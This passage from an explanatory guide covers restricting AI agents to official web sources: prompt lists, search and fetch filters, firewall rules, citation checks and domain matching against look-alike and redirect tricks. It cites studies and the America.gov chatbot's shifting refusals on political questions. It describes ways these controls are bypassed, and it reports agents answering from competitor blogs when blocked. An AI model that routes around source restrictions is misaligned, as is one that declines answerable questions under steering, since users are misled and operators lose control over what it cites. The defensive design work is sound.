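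A list of individually approved pages would need constant attention. If the city posted a new schedule at a new address, the agent couldn't use it until someone approved the page, and the old schedule would stay on the list in the meantime. Approving one section of a site for one type of document avoids this delay, because the agent can use new schedules as soon as the city posts them there.

### A list for the parking permit

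Suppose the council sets the fee, the city's parking office issues the permits, a legal publisher hosts the city's ordinances, and state law covers parking for disabled drivers. The advice service's list might then look like this:

| Question | Publisher | Site section | Type of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a permit cost? | City council | Fee schedules on the city's website | Adopted schedule in force on the date in question |
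| How do I apply? | City parking office | Parking permit pages | Current instructions |
| Who can have a permit? | City council | The city's section of the legal publisher's website | Parking ordinance in force |
| Do disabled drivers need one? | State motor vehicle agency | Disabled parking pages | State regulation or official guidance |

The agent would take the price from the 2026 schedule and answer $120. It could compare this with the parking office's page and alert staff if the two differed.

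The blog, the moving guide and the directory have the wrong publisher, as would another city's fee schedule. The resident's letter and the press release about a $135 fee are on the right website but in the wrong section. The 2024 schedule has the right publisher, section and document type, so the agent can rule out its $90 fee only by checking the schedule's end date.

The list can also be too strict. If the council cut the fee at short notice and announced it only in a press release, the agent would keep answering $120 until whoever controls the list noticed the change.

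## Ways to enforce a restriction to official publishers

The advice service has a list of official publishers, but its agent can still cite the blogger unless the service enforces the list. The service can put the list in the agent's prompt. It can also have software use the list to filter searches, check each page the agent tries to open, and check the citations in the finished answer. The prompt is the weakest control because the model may not follow it. Each software control can catch a page that the earlier controls missed.

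### The list in the prompt

In April 2026, Einarsson and colleagues measured the effect of listing trusted domains in the prompt, in an experiment separate from their expert review. They put their 287 questions about Iceland and the EU to Gemini 3 Pro twice, using the Icelandic service's own search plugin. The two prompts were identical except that one had a section on choosing sources, which named nearly 100 trusted domains and told the model to prefer them to blogs, opinion columns and social media. Of the 574 requests, 549 produced an answer.

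Some links from the search tool redirected to other pages, so the team traced them to their destinations. They counted a citation as on the list if its host (the site's name in the address) was a listed domain or a subdomain of one, as ec.europa.eu is of europa.eu.

| | List in the prompt | No list |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 275 | 274 |
| Citations | 1,183 | 1,330 |
| Share on the list | 21% | 12% |
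| Citations on the list | About 250 | About 160 |
| Citations to other sites | About 935 | About 1,170 |

Listing trusted sites in the system prompt nearly doubled the share of citations that went to them, but about four in five citations still went elsewhere. Einarsson and colleagues conclude that a system prompt can influence which sources an agent retrieves but can't restrict it to them.

A stricter prompt might do better. This one allowed the model to use other reputable sources where the list had gaps, as long as it mentioned doing so. The list omitted RÚV and Vísir, although both cover Icelandic politics, so an unlisted citation was not always a bad one. It also included Reuters, a bank and a fishing magazine, so it was not a list of official publishers. The team removed the list and the advice against blogs together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

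The small difference in set-up between the service and the experiment affected how often some outlets were cited more than the list did. The service's answers relied heavily on the anti-EU broadcaster Útvarp Saga and never cited RÚV. In the experiment, the model cited Útvarp Saga 10 times and RÚV 50 times, whether or not it was given the list. Einarsson and colleagues also scored the cited outlets by their audiences' politics, on a scale where the Icelandic population is at about 0 and positive numbers lean right. The service's citations averaged +0.17, and the experiment's averaged −0.01 with either prompt.

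The service's run and the experiment differed only in timing, by a few days, and in how they collected citations. The experiment had the model return its citations in a structured list, whereas the service extracted them from references the model wrote into its answer. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

Some developers try to get around the weakness of prompts by telling the model to add a search operator to its queries, such as "site:" followed by the city's domain. This works in Google's search box but not necessarily in an agent. Gumloop's *Why Don't Google Search Operators Work in My Agent's Web Search?* (2026) explains that none of the search providers behind its agent-building product interpret such operators. The agent's search would therefore be unrestricted, even though the query in the log includes the operator.

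### A filter in the search tool

A filter in the search tool removes pages from sites outside an approved list before the model can read them. If the list contains only the city's domain, the excerpts from the blog, the moving guide and the directory never enter the model's context, however closely they match the question.

According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, a developer using Claude models can supply allowed domains or blocked domains, but not both in one request. Each entry covers all of the domain's subdomains. For searches, an entry can also include a path, the part of the address after the domain, so the advice service could approve only the section of the city's website that holds its fee schedules. The tool rejects a badly formed entry with an error, so such a typo doesn't remove the restriction unnoticed.

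OpenAI accepts up to 100 allowed domains or 100 blocked ones, and each entry also covers its subdomains. Secondary pages disagree about the maximum. Tidyverse's documentation for an R package puts it at 20 allowed domains, but OpenAI's guide is the authority on its own tool. The difference matters for a list as long as the Icelandic one, although 18 of its entries are redundant because europa.eu already covers them. OpenAI supports filters only in its current search tool, so a service that still uses the preview version or the older Chat Completions interface has to switch to use them.

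Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, added similar filters to Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents, on August 19, 2026. According to AWS's *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026), an agent can now send its own lists of domains with each search, while an administrator sets lists for every search. Each list can hold up to 100 domains. AWS's *Domain and publish date filters for Web Search on AgentCore* explains how the two levels combine:

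allowed = administrator's allowed list ∩ agent's allowed list

blocked = administrator's blocked list ∪ agent's blocked list

The symbol ∩ keeps only the domains on both lists, and ∪ keeps those on either. If the administrator allows the city, the state motor vehicle agency and the legal publisher, and the agent asks to search the city and the blog, the search covers only the city. The agent can narrow its search but can't widen it, because the first formula removes any domain missing from the administrator's list.

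AgentCore drops the blog from the request without an error. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's search guide, a request can only narrow the organization's list, and a conflicting request returns a validation error. The error is less convenient for developers but more useful to the advice service, because it shows that the agent tried to search the blog.

AgentCore's domain filter also excludes results without a recognizable domain, and its date filter excludes results without a recognized publication date. The date filter could therefore remove a current fee schedule that the city posted as an undated PDF. It can also remove old documents that are still in force. If the city adopted its parking ordinance in 2009 and never replaced it, a search limited to the past year would miss it.

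The advice service also has to decide how to attach the filter to each search. AWS gives the example of a platform with 200 customers, each with its own approved sources, where the prompt tells the model to include the right list every time. AWS warns that this method relies on the model following instructions and isn't hard enforcement, so its promise that the healthcare customer's agent "will never cite Reddit or WebMD" is too strong. The service should have the administrator set the list, or have ordinary code add it to each request so the model can't leave it out.

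Even a working filter lets through every document in the approved part of a site, including the expired 2024 schedule.

### Filters that never reach the search

Many services don't contact a model's developer directly. They use an intermediary that offers models or search tools from several companies through one interface, and the intermediary may not pass the filter on. OpenRouter, one such intermediary, lists what happens with each provider's own search:

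| Provider of the search | Allowed domains | Blocked domains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported | Supported |
| xAI | Supported | Supported |
| OpenAI | Supported | Silently ignored |
| Perplexity | Not supported | Not supported |

The OpenAI row is the most troubling, because a developer who blocks the blog through OpenRouter gets no error and may still see it in the results. OpenAI's own guide now includes blocked domains, so the gap seems to be in the integration between OpenRouter and OpenAI. For Google's models, OpenRouter keeps the filter by switching to another search provider, Exa, or returns an error if the developer requires Google's own search. Changing the search engine may affect the citations as much as the model does.

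LiteLLM, which also connects developers to many providers, describes a similar loss in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Web Search*. It marks its domain filter as "ignored (no equivalent)" for searches through AgentCore. This fits AgentCore before August 2026, and LiteLLM may have added support for the filter since. Even if it hasn't, a list that an administrator sets in AgentCore itself should apply, because AWS enforces it after the request arrives.

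The advice service can test for this in a few minutes. It could allow only a museum's website and ask what a parking permit costs. If the search returns any page from another site, the filter isn't working. The service should also test a list of blocked domains, since OpenRouter's table shows that one kind of list can work while the other fails.

### A limit on which pages the agent can open

A search filter doesn't cover pages the agent reaches in other ways. If the tenant pastes a link to the blog and asks whether the price is right, the agent could open the page without searching. The service therefore has to apply its list when the agent opens a page as well as when it searches.

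Anthropic's fetch tool takes its own lists of allowed and blocked domains and returns an error when the agent tries to open a page they don't permit. The tool also opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, so the model can't open one it has made up. The link the tenant pasted meets that condition, so only the domain list stops the agent from opening the blog.

The same list can behave differently in the search and fetch tools. According to Anthropic's current guide, an entry with a path never matches any page in the fetch tool. If the service approved only the city's fee section, the agent could find the current schedule in a search but couldn't open it. Someone would soon notice that failure, but a blocked entry with a path is riskier, because an entry meant to keep the agent out of the city's archive of old schedules would block nothing. An earlier version of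 the fetch guide listed paths as supported, so a service that wrote its lists then should check them.

Redirects can also bypass an allowlist. The city's website might forward an old address to a private payment company, or an approved page might contain a link that forwards to any site. The software has to check the destination as well as the address the agent requested. Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* describes such a check in the version of its desktop app that runs on other companies' cloud services. The app compares every address, including each redirect's destination, with an allowlist before requesting it.

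That allowlist doesn't apply to the app's web search. The search results could still include an excerpt from the blog, and the model could answer $75 without opening the page. A limit on opening pages can therefore supplement the search filter but can't replace it. The app also handles subdomains differently from Anthropic's developer tools. In the app, an entry such as \*.example.com covers the subdomains but not example.com itself. In the developer tools, that entry is invalid, and a plain example.com covers both.

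An institution can also enforce the restriction in its network, outside the agent. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026) shows how to configure a firewall that permits connections to approved domains, refuses all others and logs the attempts. A mistake in the agent's code can't switch the firewall off. But the firewall identifies a site only by the domain name a program sends when it opens an encrypted connection, so it can't allow the city's fee schedules and block its residents' letters if both are on the same site. It also doesn't affect searches that the model's provider runs on its own servers.

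### A check on the finished answer

The last control checks the addresses cited in the answer against the trusted list. It doesn't depend on how a page reached the agent, so it also works when an intermediary has dropped the search filter. In the Icelandic experiment, a check like this would have rejected about 79% of the citations produced with the trusted list in the prompt.

The software should also check the complete list of consulted pages, which OpenAI provides on request, because an unapproved page may have influenced the answer even if the answer cites only approved sites. That list can also include live sports, weather and finance feeds, which have a label instead of an ordinary domain, so the service has to decide separately whether to allow them. Anthropic's newer search tool lets developers leave some search results out of the response. A service that checks sources afterwards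 should keep the default setting, which returns them in full.

If a citation fails, the agent has to rewrite the answer without that page or treat the question as unanswerable from the list. The software shouldn't just delete the link, because the tenant would then see "$75" with no source, which is worse than seeing the blog.

Checking that a cited address is official won't catch an answer that takes a wrong price from a blog but links to the city's page. Finding the error requires reading the page.

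### Matching an address correctly

All three software controls rely on deciding whether an address belongs to a listed domain. The decision sounds trivial, but a careless rule can admit sites that only look official. The following pseudocode, a sketch of a program in near-English, does it safely and repeats it at each stage:

```
on_list(address, allowlist):
    final = follow_redirects(address)
    if final could not be reached:
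        return false
    host = hostname(final)     # lowercase, ASCII form
    for domain in allowlist:
        if host == domain or host ends with "." + domain:
            return true
    return false

answer(question, allowlist):
    results = search(question)
    keep each result where on_list(result.address)
    pages = open(results)
    keep each page where on_list(page.final_address)
    if no page is left:
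        return nothing_on_list(question)
    draft = write_answer(question, pages)
    if draft has no citations, or any citation fails on_list:
        return nothing_on_list(question)
    return draft
```

The dot in the line that compares the host with each listed domain prevents the common mistake of checking only that the host ends with the same letters. If the city's website is rivertown.example, that check would also accept payrivertown.example, which anyone could register. The rule here accepts only rivertown.example itself and hosts that end in .rivertown.example. A domain's owner controls its subdomains, so parking.rivertown.example can exist only if the city, or someone it has authorized, created it.

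Ownership of a host name is determined from right to left. The look-alike rivertown.example.permit-help.test therefore belongs to whoever owns permit-help.test, even though it begins with the city's full domain.

| Address the agent finds | Host after redirects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| rivertown.example/fees/2026 ($120) | rivertown.example | Accept |
| parking.rivertown.example/permits ($120) | parking.rivertown.example | Accept |
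| A short link to the 2026 schedule ($120) | rivertown.example | Accept |
| permit-blog.test/parking ($75) | permit-blog.test | Reject |
| rivertown.example.permit-help.test ($75) | rivertown.example.permit-help.test | Reject |
| payrivertown.example ($75) | payrivertown.example | Reject |
| A forwarding link on the city's site to the blog ($75) | permit-blog.test | Reject |
| rivertown.example/fees/2024 ($90) | rivertown.example | Accept |

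As the last row shows, the check can't rule out the 2024 schedule, because only an end date can do that. To exclude the press release and the resident's letter, the software would also have to compare the URL's path with the approved section. It should match whole segments of the path, so that approving "/fees" doesn't also approve "/fees-archive".

Some look-alike domains differ from the real one by a single character that looks the same on screen. Anthropic gives the example of amazon.com written with a Cyrillic "а". Converting the host to its ASCII form solves this, because that form uses only basic Latin letters, digits and hyphens, so the Cyrillic version is spelled in a visibly different way. The software should also use an established library to extract the host, because the first domain name in an address isn't always the host. In an address that starts with rivertown.example@permit-blog.test,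 the part before the @ is a user name, and the page comes from permit-blog.test.

Even a correct rule can give bad results if the list is poorly chosen. The Icelandic list includes gov.uk. Most British councils have websites ending in .gov.uk, so a rule that accepts true subdomains admits all of those sites, and a tenant in Leeds could get a parking price from Bristol. The list also includes doi.org, which forwards readers to the publishers of academic papers. A check on the final address would apply to the publisher's site, so an institution that wants those papers has to list the publishers too.

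### When nothing on the list answers

A strict list will sometimes leave the agent with no pages to read. When a search matches no pages, Anthropic's tool returns an empty list of results and no error. The model might then answer from memory, and if the blog was in its training data, the tenant could still get the answer "$75". The pseudocode therefore stops if no pages are left, before the model writes anything.

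A search that fails for technical reasons can look like one that found nothing. Anthropic's service reports such errors inside a response with a success code, so software that checks only the code will miss them. The advice service should retry a failed search. Otherwise, an agent that has only reached its search limit might tell the tenant that the city publishes no permit fee.

Cases where the official pages are on topic but don't contain the answer are harder to detect. The software can't identify them from the addresses, and the model may miss them too, as GPT-4o often did in the Singapore test.

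When the service finds no answer from the publishers on its list, it can decline to answer, ask a person, or search more widely and label any source from outside the list. The best choice depends mostly on how much harm a wrong answer could do and whether any official body is responsible for the fact.

| Question | Why the list has no answer | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| What does a permit cost? | The city's website is down | Decline for now and give the parking office's phone number |
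| When is the deadline to contest my eviction? | The court's page doesn't cover this tenant's situation | Ask a person |
| Which streets near the station fill up first? | No public body publishes this | Search the open web and label the answer |

Declining to answer is the simplest option and usually the safest. Einarsson and colleagues say an honest refusal is close to what one wants from a public service, and they recommend expanding the curated collection rather than loosening the model's reliance on it. A refusal is more useful if it names the places the agent searched and the organization that would have the answer. The service should record the questions it declines, because repeated refusals on one subject suggest that the list lacks a publisher.

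Sometimes the trusted list omits the institution's own material. Einarsson and colleagues left the Icelandic service's archive off the list so that they could judge the other sources, and reviewers noticed that some web answers cited weaker pages when the archive had a good article. They suggest adding the archive for regular use.

A staff member can phone the city, read a document the software can't open, or decide that a new publisher belongs on the list. To save time, the agent should pass on the question, its searches and any pages the filter rejected. But the tenant has to wait, so the agent should tell the tenant roughly how long and mention any deadline that might pass in the meantime.

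If a service enforces its list of allowed domains properly, the agent can search more widely only through a separate tool. Under AWS's rules, for instance, the agent can't add a domain that the administrator left out. The service would have to set up a second search tool with a longer list or none, and have its software decide when the agent may use it. Similarly, Google Cloud keeps all web search off for Claude models in an organization's projects until an administrator turns it on.

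The software rather than the model should attach the label, since a model that overlooks an instruction about sources might also overlook one about labels. The label should appear beside the claim, so the tenant sees it before acting on the price. It could read: "We found no official source. This figure comes from a private blog, and the city may charge a different fee." The service should keep such answers out of its curated database.

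It is unknown whether a label like this changes what people do. Einarsson and colleagues propose showing users information about sources and letting them choose which sites a search may cover, but they present both as untested ideas and call for a study of how they affect trust and checking. Until such a study is done, a label is better suited to low-stakes questions, such as one about busy streets, than to high-stakes ones, such as one about an eviction.

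## What the restriction gains and what it costs

An enforced allowlist keeps the blogger's $75 figure out of the tenant's answer, but it also excludes every good page outside the list, so it could make an agent's answers better or worse overall. The clearest measurement of its effect comes from neurology, where doctors rated the same models with and without a restriction.

### Two permitted websites

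*Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) tested three web-searching models from Perplexity on 130 questions, half asking for a fact and half describing a patient. Each model answered every question four times with the whole web available and four times with its search limited to aan.com and neurology.org, the domains of the American Academy of Neurology (AAN) and its journals. For comparison, the study also tested OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals that searches medical literature.

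Two neurologists rated each answer as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system produced it, and a third settled their disagreements. An answer with a sound recommendation counted as correct even if its reasoning had a minor error.

| System | Correct with open search | Correct with the two domains only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |
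| OpenEvidence (searches its own index) | Not tested | 82.5%, without this restriction |

The restriction helped Sonar, the weakest model, most. Restricted Sonar nearly matched Sonar-Pro searching the open web, so a good source list may partly make up for using a cheaper model. The study appeared in October 2025, but the Perplexity runs date from March 18 of that year and used models built on Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. Current models may gain less, since the two stronger models gained less than half as much as Sonar.

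The restriction did less to prevent plainly wrong answers, including potentially harmful ones. Sonar gave wrong answers 11.7% of the time on the open web, and the restriction cut that rate by about a third. The rate hardly changed for the two stronger models, whose improvement came almost entirely from answers that would otherwise have been incomplete or slightly misleading. That improvement is useful, but a hospital that adopts a list mainly to prevent dangerous advice should expect a smaller benefit than the headline figures.

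Masanneck and colleagues also examined whether an answer's rating depended on the kind of source it cited. They reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome with probability *p* are

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

so an 80% chance is odds of 4. An odds ratio of 0.5 halves the odds to 2, which is a 67% chance.

Sonar's answers had half the odds of a higher rating when they cited at least one nonprofessional source, such as a news site or a blog (odds ratio 0.50), and about twice the odds when they cited the AAN or one of its journals (2.18). For Sonar-Pro, only AAN citations were significantly associated with ratings (6.85), and for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro neither kind was. These ratios don't show that the sources caused the ratings, because a hard question could both lead a model to a blog and make a bad answer more likely. The comparison between open and restricted search is better evidence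 of cause, since the questions and models stayed the same.

### The answers were already on the list

The 130 questions came from an earlier study by the same group, *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*. Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025) chose five topics from each of 13 AAN guidelines and wrote a factual question and a patient case on each topic. The AAN publishes its guidelines on its website and often in its journals, so the team knew before the later experiment that the two permitted domains held the answers.

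The earlier study had a milder version of the same problem. GPT-4o answered 87% of the questions correctly when it could search the 13 guidelines, compared with 67% for a different model that searched the web. Masanneck and colleagues warned that this comparison might favor GPT-4o because the questions came from the same guidelines it searched. They suggested limiting the web model to authoritative domains, which the later experiment did.

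The paper defends the experiment's result by noting that some of the questions were paraphrased, half required applying a guideline to a patient, and no model came close to a perfect score. OpenEvidence also did about as well with a much broader literature, which the paper presents as a sign that the authority of the sources mattered more than the particular website.

The comparison with OpenEvidence is weak support. OpenEvidence scored 82.5%, about the same as the two stronger Perplexity models on the open web, and its maker has not published its technical details. The comparison can't show how much a list of authoritative sites adds when the questions weren't drawn from those sites. Masanneck and colleagues propose a better test, which keeps the AAN questions but restricts the search to European guidelines.

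That test would matter to the team's own colleagues at a hospital in Düsseldorf, where an American society's guideline may not apply. Models already seem to handle American guidance better. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* reports that, with web search, OpenAI's o3 followed US guidelines in 90% of cases and non-US guidelines in 80%. For a DeepSeek model, the figures were 80% and 50%. Each figure rests on 30 cases, and only the DeepSeek gap was statistically significant. Still, a list of American bodies is unlikely to help a German doctor with non-US guidelines.

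### How much the list has to cover

A rough calculation shows how much depends on coverage. Suppose a list contains the answers to a share *c* of an institution's questions. The restricted agent answers those questions as accurately as in the neurology experiment and declines the rest, while the unrestricted agent answers everything at its open-web accuracy. The restriction then produces more correct answers only if

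*c* × restricted accuracy > open accuracy

*c* has to exceed 0.604 / 0.781, or about 77%, for Sonar and 91% for each of the two stronger models. The list has to be more complete for a model that performs better without one. The Icelandic service's archive, which is a database and not an allowlist, led to an answer in fewer than half of its evaluations.

Correct answers are not the only thing that counts, though. If the list covers 80% of the questions, Sonar-Pro would do roughly this per 100 questions:

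| | Correct | Inaccurate or wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open search | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Restricted search | 70 | 10 | 20 |

Here the restriction prevents ten faulty answers but also loses ten correct ones. A tenants' service would probably accept that trade for eviction deadlines but not for advice on where to park a moving van. These figures hold only if the agent always declines when the listed sources are insufficient. GPT-4o often failed to decline in the Singapore test, and each such failure would move a question from the last column to another.

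### Tests with other questions

The closest evidence from 2026 compares whole products on questions that clinicians asked. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), reviewers who already used OpenEvidence rated it above GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on accuracy, source quality and three other measures, though they may have preferred the style they were used to. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which three general models instead outperformed two specialized clinical tools, including on clinicians' real queries. Specialized tools differ from general models in their instructions and design as well as their sources, so neither result isolates the effect of restricting sources.

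*CLEAR* (2026), which describes a system for medical questions, offers a cleaner comparison because the model stayed the same. It was o3-mini, which is now old. On a set of questions called NEJM-QA, the model scored as follows:

| What the model could use | Score |
|---|---|
| Its own knowledge only | 84.12 |
| A local collection of documents | 80.76 |
| Online search | 78.32 |
| All three, with software that weighs them against each other | 85.04 |

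The local collection beat online search here and, by 92.14 to 87.82, on a second set of questions, which favors controlled sources over the open web. But on NEJM-QA, the model did better with no documents than with either source alone. Evidently, even a vetted passage can make a model miss a question it would otherwise have answered correctly, perhaps because the passage is on topic but doesn't settle the answer.

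None of these experiments tests an agent restricted to official sites on a realistic mix of questions, only some of which have official answers. Until one does, the neurology gains of 8 to 18 percentage points are best read as what a restriction can achieve when the permitted sites contain the answer.

### Questions without an official answer

Official publishers don't cover some of the tenant's questions, such as how long residents usually circle before finding a parking space. Residents write about this on forums that the list excludes.

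One response is to choose the list after seeing the question. Masanneck and colleagues suggest a two-stage design in which a small model selects the permitted sources based on the question, the medical field and who is asking. A second model then searches only those sources. The first model could send a question about the permit fee to the council's schedules and a question about finding a space to residents' forums. The team has not tested this design, and it would depend heavily on the first model's judgment. If that model misclassified a fee question, the second would search the forums where people still quote $75.

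### Official sites that agents can't read

Sometimes the official answer exists but the agent can't get to it. The site may block automated visitors, or load its text with JavaScript that the agent doesn't run. *AX is the New AEO* (Finder, Elovic and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents do then. AX stands for "agent experience" and AEO for "answer-engine optimization", two terms from the business of making websites visible to AI systems.

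The study concerns businesses rather than public bodies, but a business is the official publisher of its own prices. Finder and colleagues work for ora, a company that scores websites on how easily agents can fetch and read them, and so has an interest in finding that its score matters. They used the score to choose 528 "agent-ready" businesses and 528 that were not, and matched the groups on how well known the businesses were.

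Four agents, running on Claude and GPT models, then answered questions about each business's prices, features and set-up in 37,927 runs. A model judged where the text of each answer came from. On agent-ready sites, 78% came from the business's own pages and 12% from web search results, compared with 58% and 25% on the others. The team didn't match the groups on how much each site publishes, so part of the difference may be because companies that block agents also publish less.

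In about 99% of the runs in which an agent hit a dead end on the site, it still gave an answer. In one run, the website of the software company HashiCorp blocked the agent twice. The agent searched the web seven times and ended up on the blogs of two competitors.

The team could check accuracy for 131 of the businesses. Agent-ready businesses got only slightly more accurate answers than the others (51.7% and 49.8%), a difference that was not significant. A narrower comparison held the business, agent and type of question fixed, and compared answers built only from the business's site with the rest:

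| | Built from the business's own site | Built with other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all questions | 48.3% | 34.3% |
| Accuracy, prices | 60.4% | 36.9% |
| Accuracy, set-up | 23.9% | 23.5% |
| Answers with none of the requested facts | 6.7% | 25.0% |

The price figures support a preference for official pages, at least when the agent can read them. When it can't, answers that used other sources still got more than a third of the price facts right, whereas an agent restricted to a strict list would have had to decline. Most of the failures were omissions. With other sources, the share of facts that answers got wrong rose only from 4% to 6%, while the share they never mentioned rose from 29% to 45%.

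For a parking fee, a refusal is still the better result, because the tenant needs one figure and cannot tell whether it is among the third that are correct. If the city's site blocks the agent, the institution's staff can open the fee schedule in a browser and add it to the curated database, or ask the city to let the agent in. Neither fix works for a fact that the city has never published.

An agent's search may also fail to find a readable official page, as often happened in the civic test. Liu and colleagues found that several rounds of search raised the ten models' accuracy by an average of 10 percentage points over no search, while a single retrieval raised it by less than one point. A restricted agent should therefore search several times before it declines. However, all the civic questions, like the neurology questions, came from official pages, so the test can't show what happens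 when no such page exists.

### Official bodies that are wrong

An official publisher can be mistaken, even about the law. Liu and colleagues recall that New York City's MyCity chatbot told small business owners that they could fire employees who report harassment. If the city had posted that advice on a web page, an agent restricted to the city's domain could have cited it, and the citation would have passed a check of its address.

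A list that matches each question with the responsible body catches some of these errors. For employment law, it would name the legislature or the agency that enforces the law, so the city's advice would not count as official.

The same distinction applies to a city's claims about its own success. If the parking office announces that permits have cut congestion by a third, the announcement is the official source for what the office claimed. Establishing that congestion fell still takes evidence, and the office has an interest in saying it did.

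Official and professional bodies also disagree with each other, and a short list of sources can hide this. *ARCagent* (2026) describes an agent that answers medical questions from a curated base in which some guidelines conflict. With the full base, it scored 92.5% on questions about those conflicts. The score fell to 90.7% when the developers removed the source for one side, and to 88.5% when they removed all the guidelines. The first drop is small and could be due to chance. But the score understates the loss to a reader who gets only one side, because the answer doesn't show that another official view exists.

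### A government chatbot that contradicted the president

On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about federal services. It draws on about 29,000 government websites and runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok (Stan, 2026, *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*). The White House's National Design Studio built it, and the General Services Administration operates it. It is a large-scale example of an agent that answers from official publishers, and the government that runs it also publishes the sources it cites.

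Reporters from the Associated Press tested it on the first day. Their report, ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), notes that the site attributes its answers to "official government sources". Several of those answers contradicted President Trump:

| Subject | The chatbot's answer | Trump's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 election | Federal sources do not show that widespread fraud changed the outcome | Fraud cost Trump the election |
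| Third term | The Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and Trump has been elected twice | Has suggested seeking one |
| The Pentagon | Headquarters of the Department of Defense | Rebranded it the Department of War |
| Climate | Recent warming comes largely from human greenhouse gas emissions | Has called climate change a "hoax" |

These answers count in favor of the restriction. The government chatbot contradicted the president's claims even though it was limited to government sources, because the federal record is the work of many bodies over many years, and most of it predates the current dispute. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reached a similar view of the first day's answers, according to *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times.

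The Pentagon answer shows a limit of restricting an agent to official sources. Older federal pages use one name for the department and Trump's order promotes another. An allowlist admits both sources and offers no way to choose between the names.

### The answers change

The chatbot's behavior began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When asked again about the 2020 election, it said it couldn't answer "political questions". According to ABC News, it gave the same response when reporters asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

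The next day's answers were inconsistent. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports that the chatbot refused to say who won the 2020 election when Lotz asked at about 9:15 a.m., while it told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won. By the time the article appeared later that day, Lotz was again getting answers like those of the first day. The chatbot also kept correcting some of Trump's claims. The Straits Times reports that on the same day it cited federal price data against the claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

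Nobody outside the government has established why the answers changed. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that the causes could be innocent. A question may be so close to the model's limit for "too political" that the response varies by chance, Gemini and Grok may respond to it differently, and the site may reuse stored answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organization that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could explain the changes but said the guardrails might also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants. The General Services Administration did not immediately respond to a request for information about those guardrails.

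Whatever the cause, a lack of sources doesn't explain the refusals. The federal record shows who won in 2020 and whether the House impeached a president. The chatbot had answered the election question from that record hours earlier, and nothing suggests that the pages had disappeared. A list of permitted sources controls which pages an agent may use but doesn't affect the instructions that determine which questions it will answer. In this case, the same administration controls both the list and the instructions.

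The administration also controls many of the pages, including the federal climate-science pages behind the chatbot's answer on warming. If an agency rewrote those pages, an agent restricted to government websites would repeat the new text and link to it as official. There is no report that this has happened to America.gov, but an institution that relies on one government's publications can't detect such changes from those publications alone. It can reduce the risk by listing bodies that answer to different people, such as courts, legislatures and state agencies, and by keeping dated copies of the pages it uses.

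Journalists noticed the changes by asking the same questions again and comparing the answers. An institution could do this routinely with a fixed set of questions, including some that its leaders would prefer the agent to avoid.

### Who controls the list

Einarsson and colleagues accept that an approved list would make a public service more reliable. They object that the list would give editorial power to whoever maintains it, which is an uncomfortable role for a public body and conflicts with open access to information. They also doubt that an AI company should decide which sources deserve trust.

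Their own study shows how casually such power can arise. The trusted domains in the Icelandic prompt came from esbvaktin.is, a fact-checking project that a doctoral student had built with the help of a language model. The team chose it partly because it was open about its methods. Still, a service for a national referendum was using one project's judgments to steer its agent, and the list left out the public broadcaster. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that their "trusted" label may carry over the project's biases. The omission had limited effect because the prompt did not enforce the list, but a strict allowlist would have removed the broadcaster from every answer.

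They discuss three alternatives to an approved list. The service could show readers which sources it used and why. An independent organization could label sources for trustworthiness, so that the service writing the answers doesn't also judge the evidence. Or users could choose which sites or kinds of source the agent may search before they ask a question, though few mainstream systems allow this.

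Disclosure lets readers decide which sources to trust, but they may decide badly. Einarsson and colleagues note that people were poor judges of online sources long before chatbots existed. The tenant with three links to "$75" can see every source and still gets the wrong price. Independent labels would help, but whoever assigns them needs a definition of trustworthiness, and people who disagree about the sources will probably disagree about the definition too.

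Letting users choose which sources to search suits those who know the subject. A housing lawyer could restrict a search to courts and statutes in a few seconds, whereas a tenant may not know which office sets the fee. On a political question, a user could select only outlets that share their opinion and get a one-sided answer whose links are all sound. Checking sources one at a time doesn't reveal this imbalance, so Einarsson and colleagues recommend that reviewers also judge whether the answer as a whole is balanced.

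The dispute is easier to settle for some questions than for others. Listing the city council as the source for its $120 parking fee takes almost no editorial judgment, because the council sets the fee. An enforced restriction has little downside there and prevents a common error. But no official body can settle whether Iceland should resume talks with the European Union, and a list of official publishers would mostly convey the views of the governments and institutions involved. The case for disclosure and a broad choice of sources is much stronger for questions like this.

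An institution that enforces a list can make its power easier to challenge. The advice service could publish the list, record who changed each entry and why, and give tenants and publishers a way to object. Users could still limit a search to part of the list, such as the council alone. The service would also need to publish the subjects on which the agent declines to answer, since America.gov's refusals would not have appeared in any list of its sources.

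## Recording where a claim came from and passing it on

Suppose the agent tells the tenant that a permit costs $120, but a clerk at the parking office insists it costs $90. Someone at the advice service then has to find out where the $120 came from. The link in the answer may not show this, because the city could have changed the page since the agent read it. A provenance record is structured data attached to the claim that lets someone who had no part in the research retrace it.

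### What the record has to hold

Here is a record for the $120 answer, assuming that the agent took the price from the council's 2026 fee schedule:

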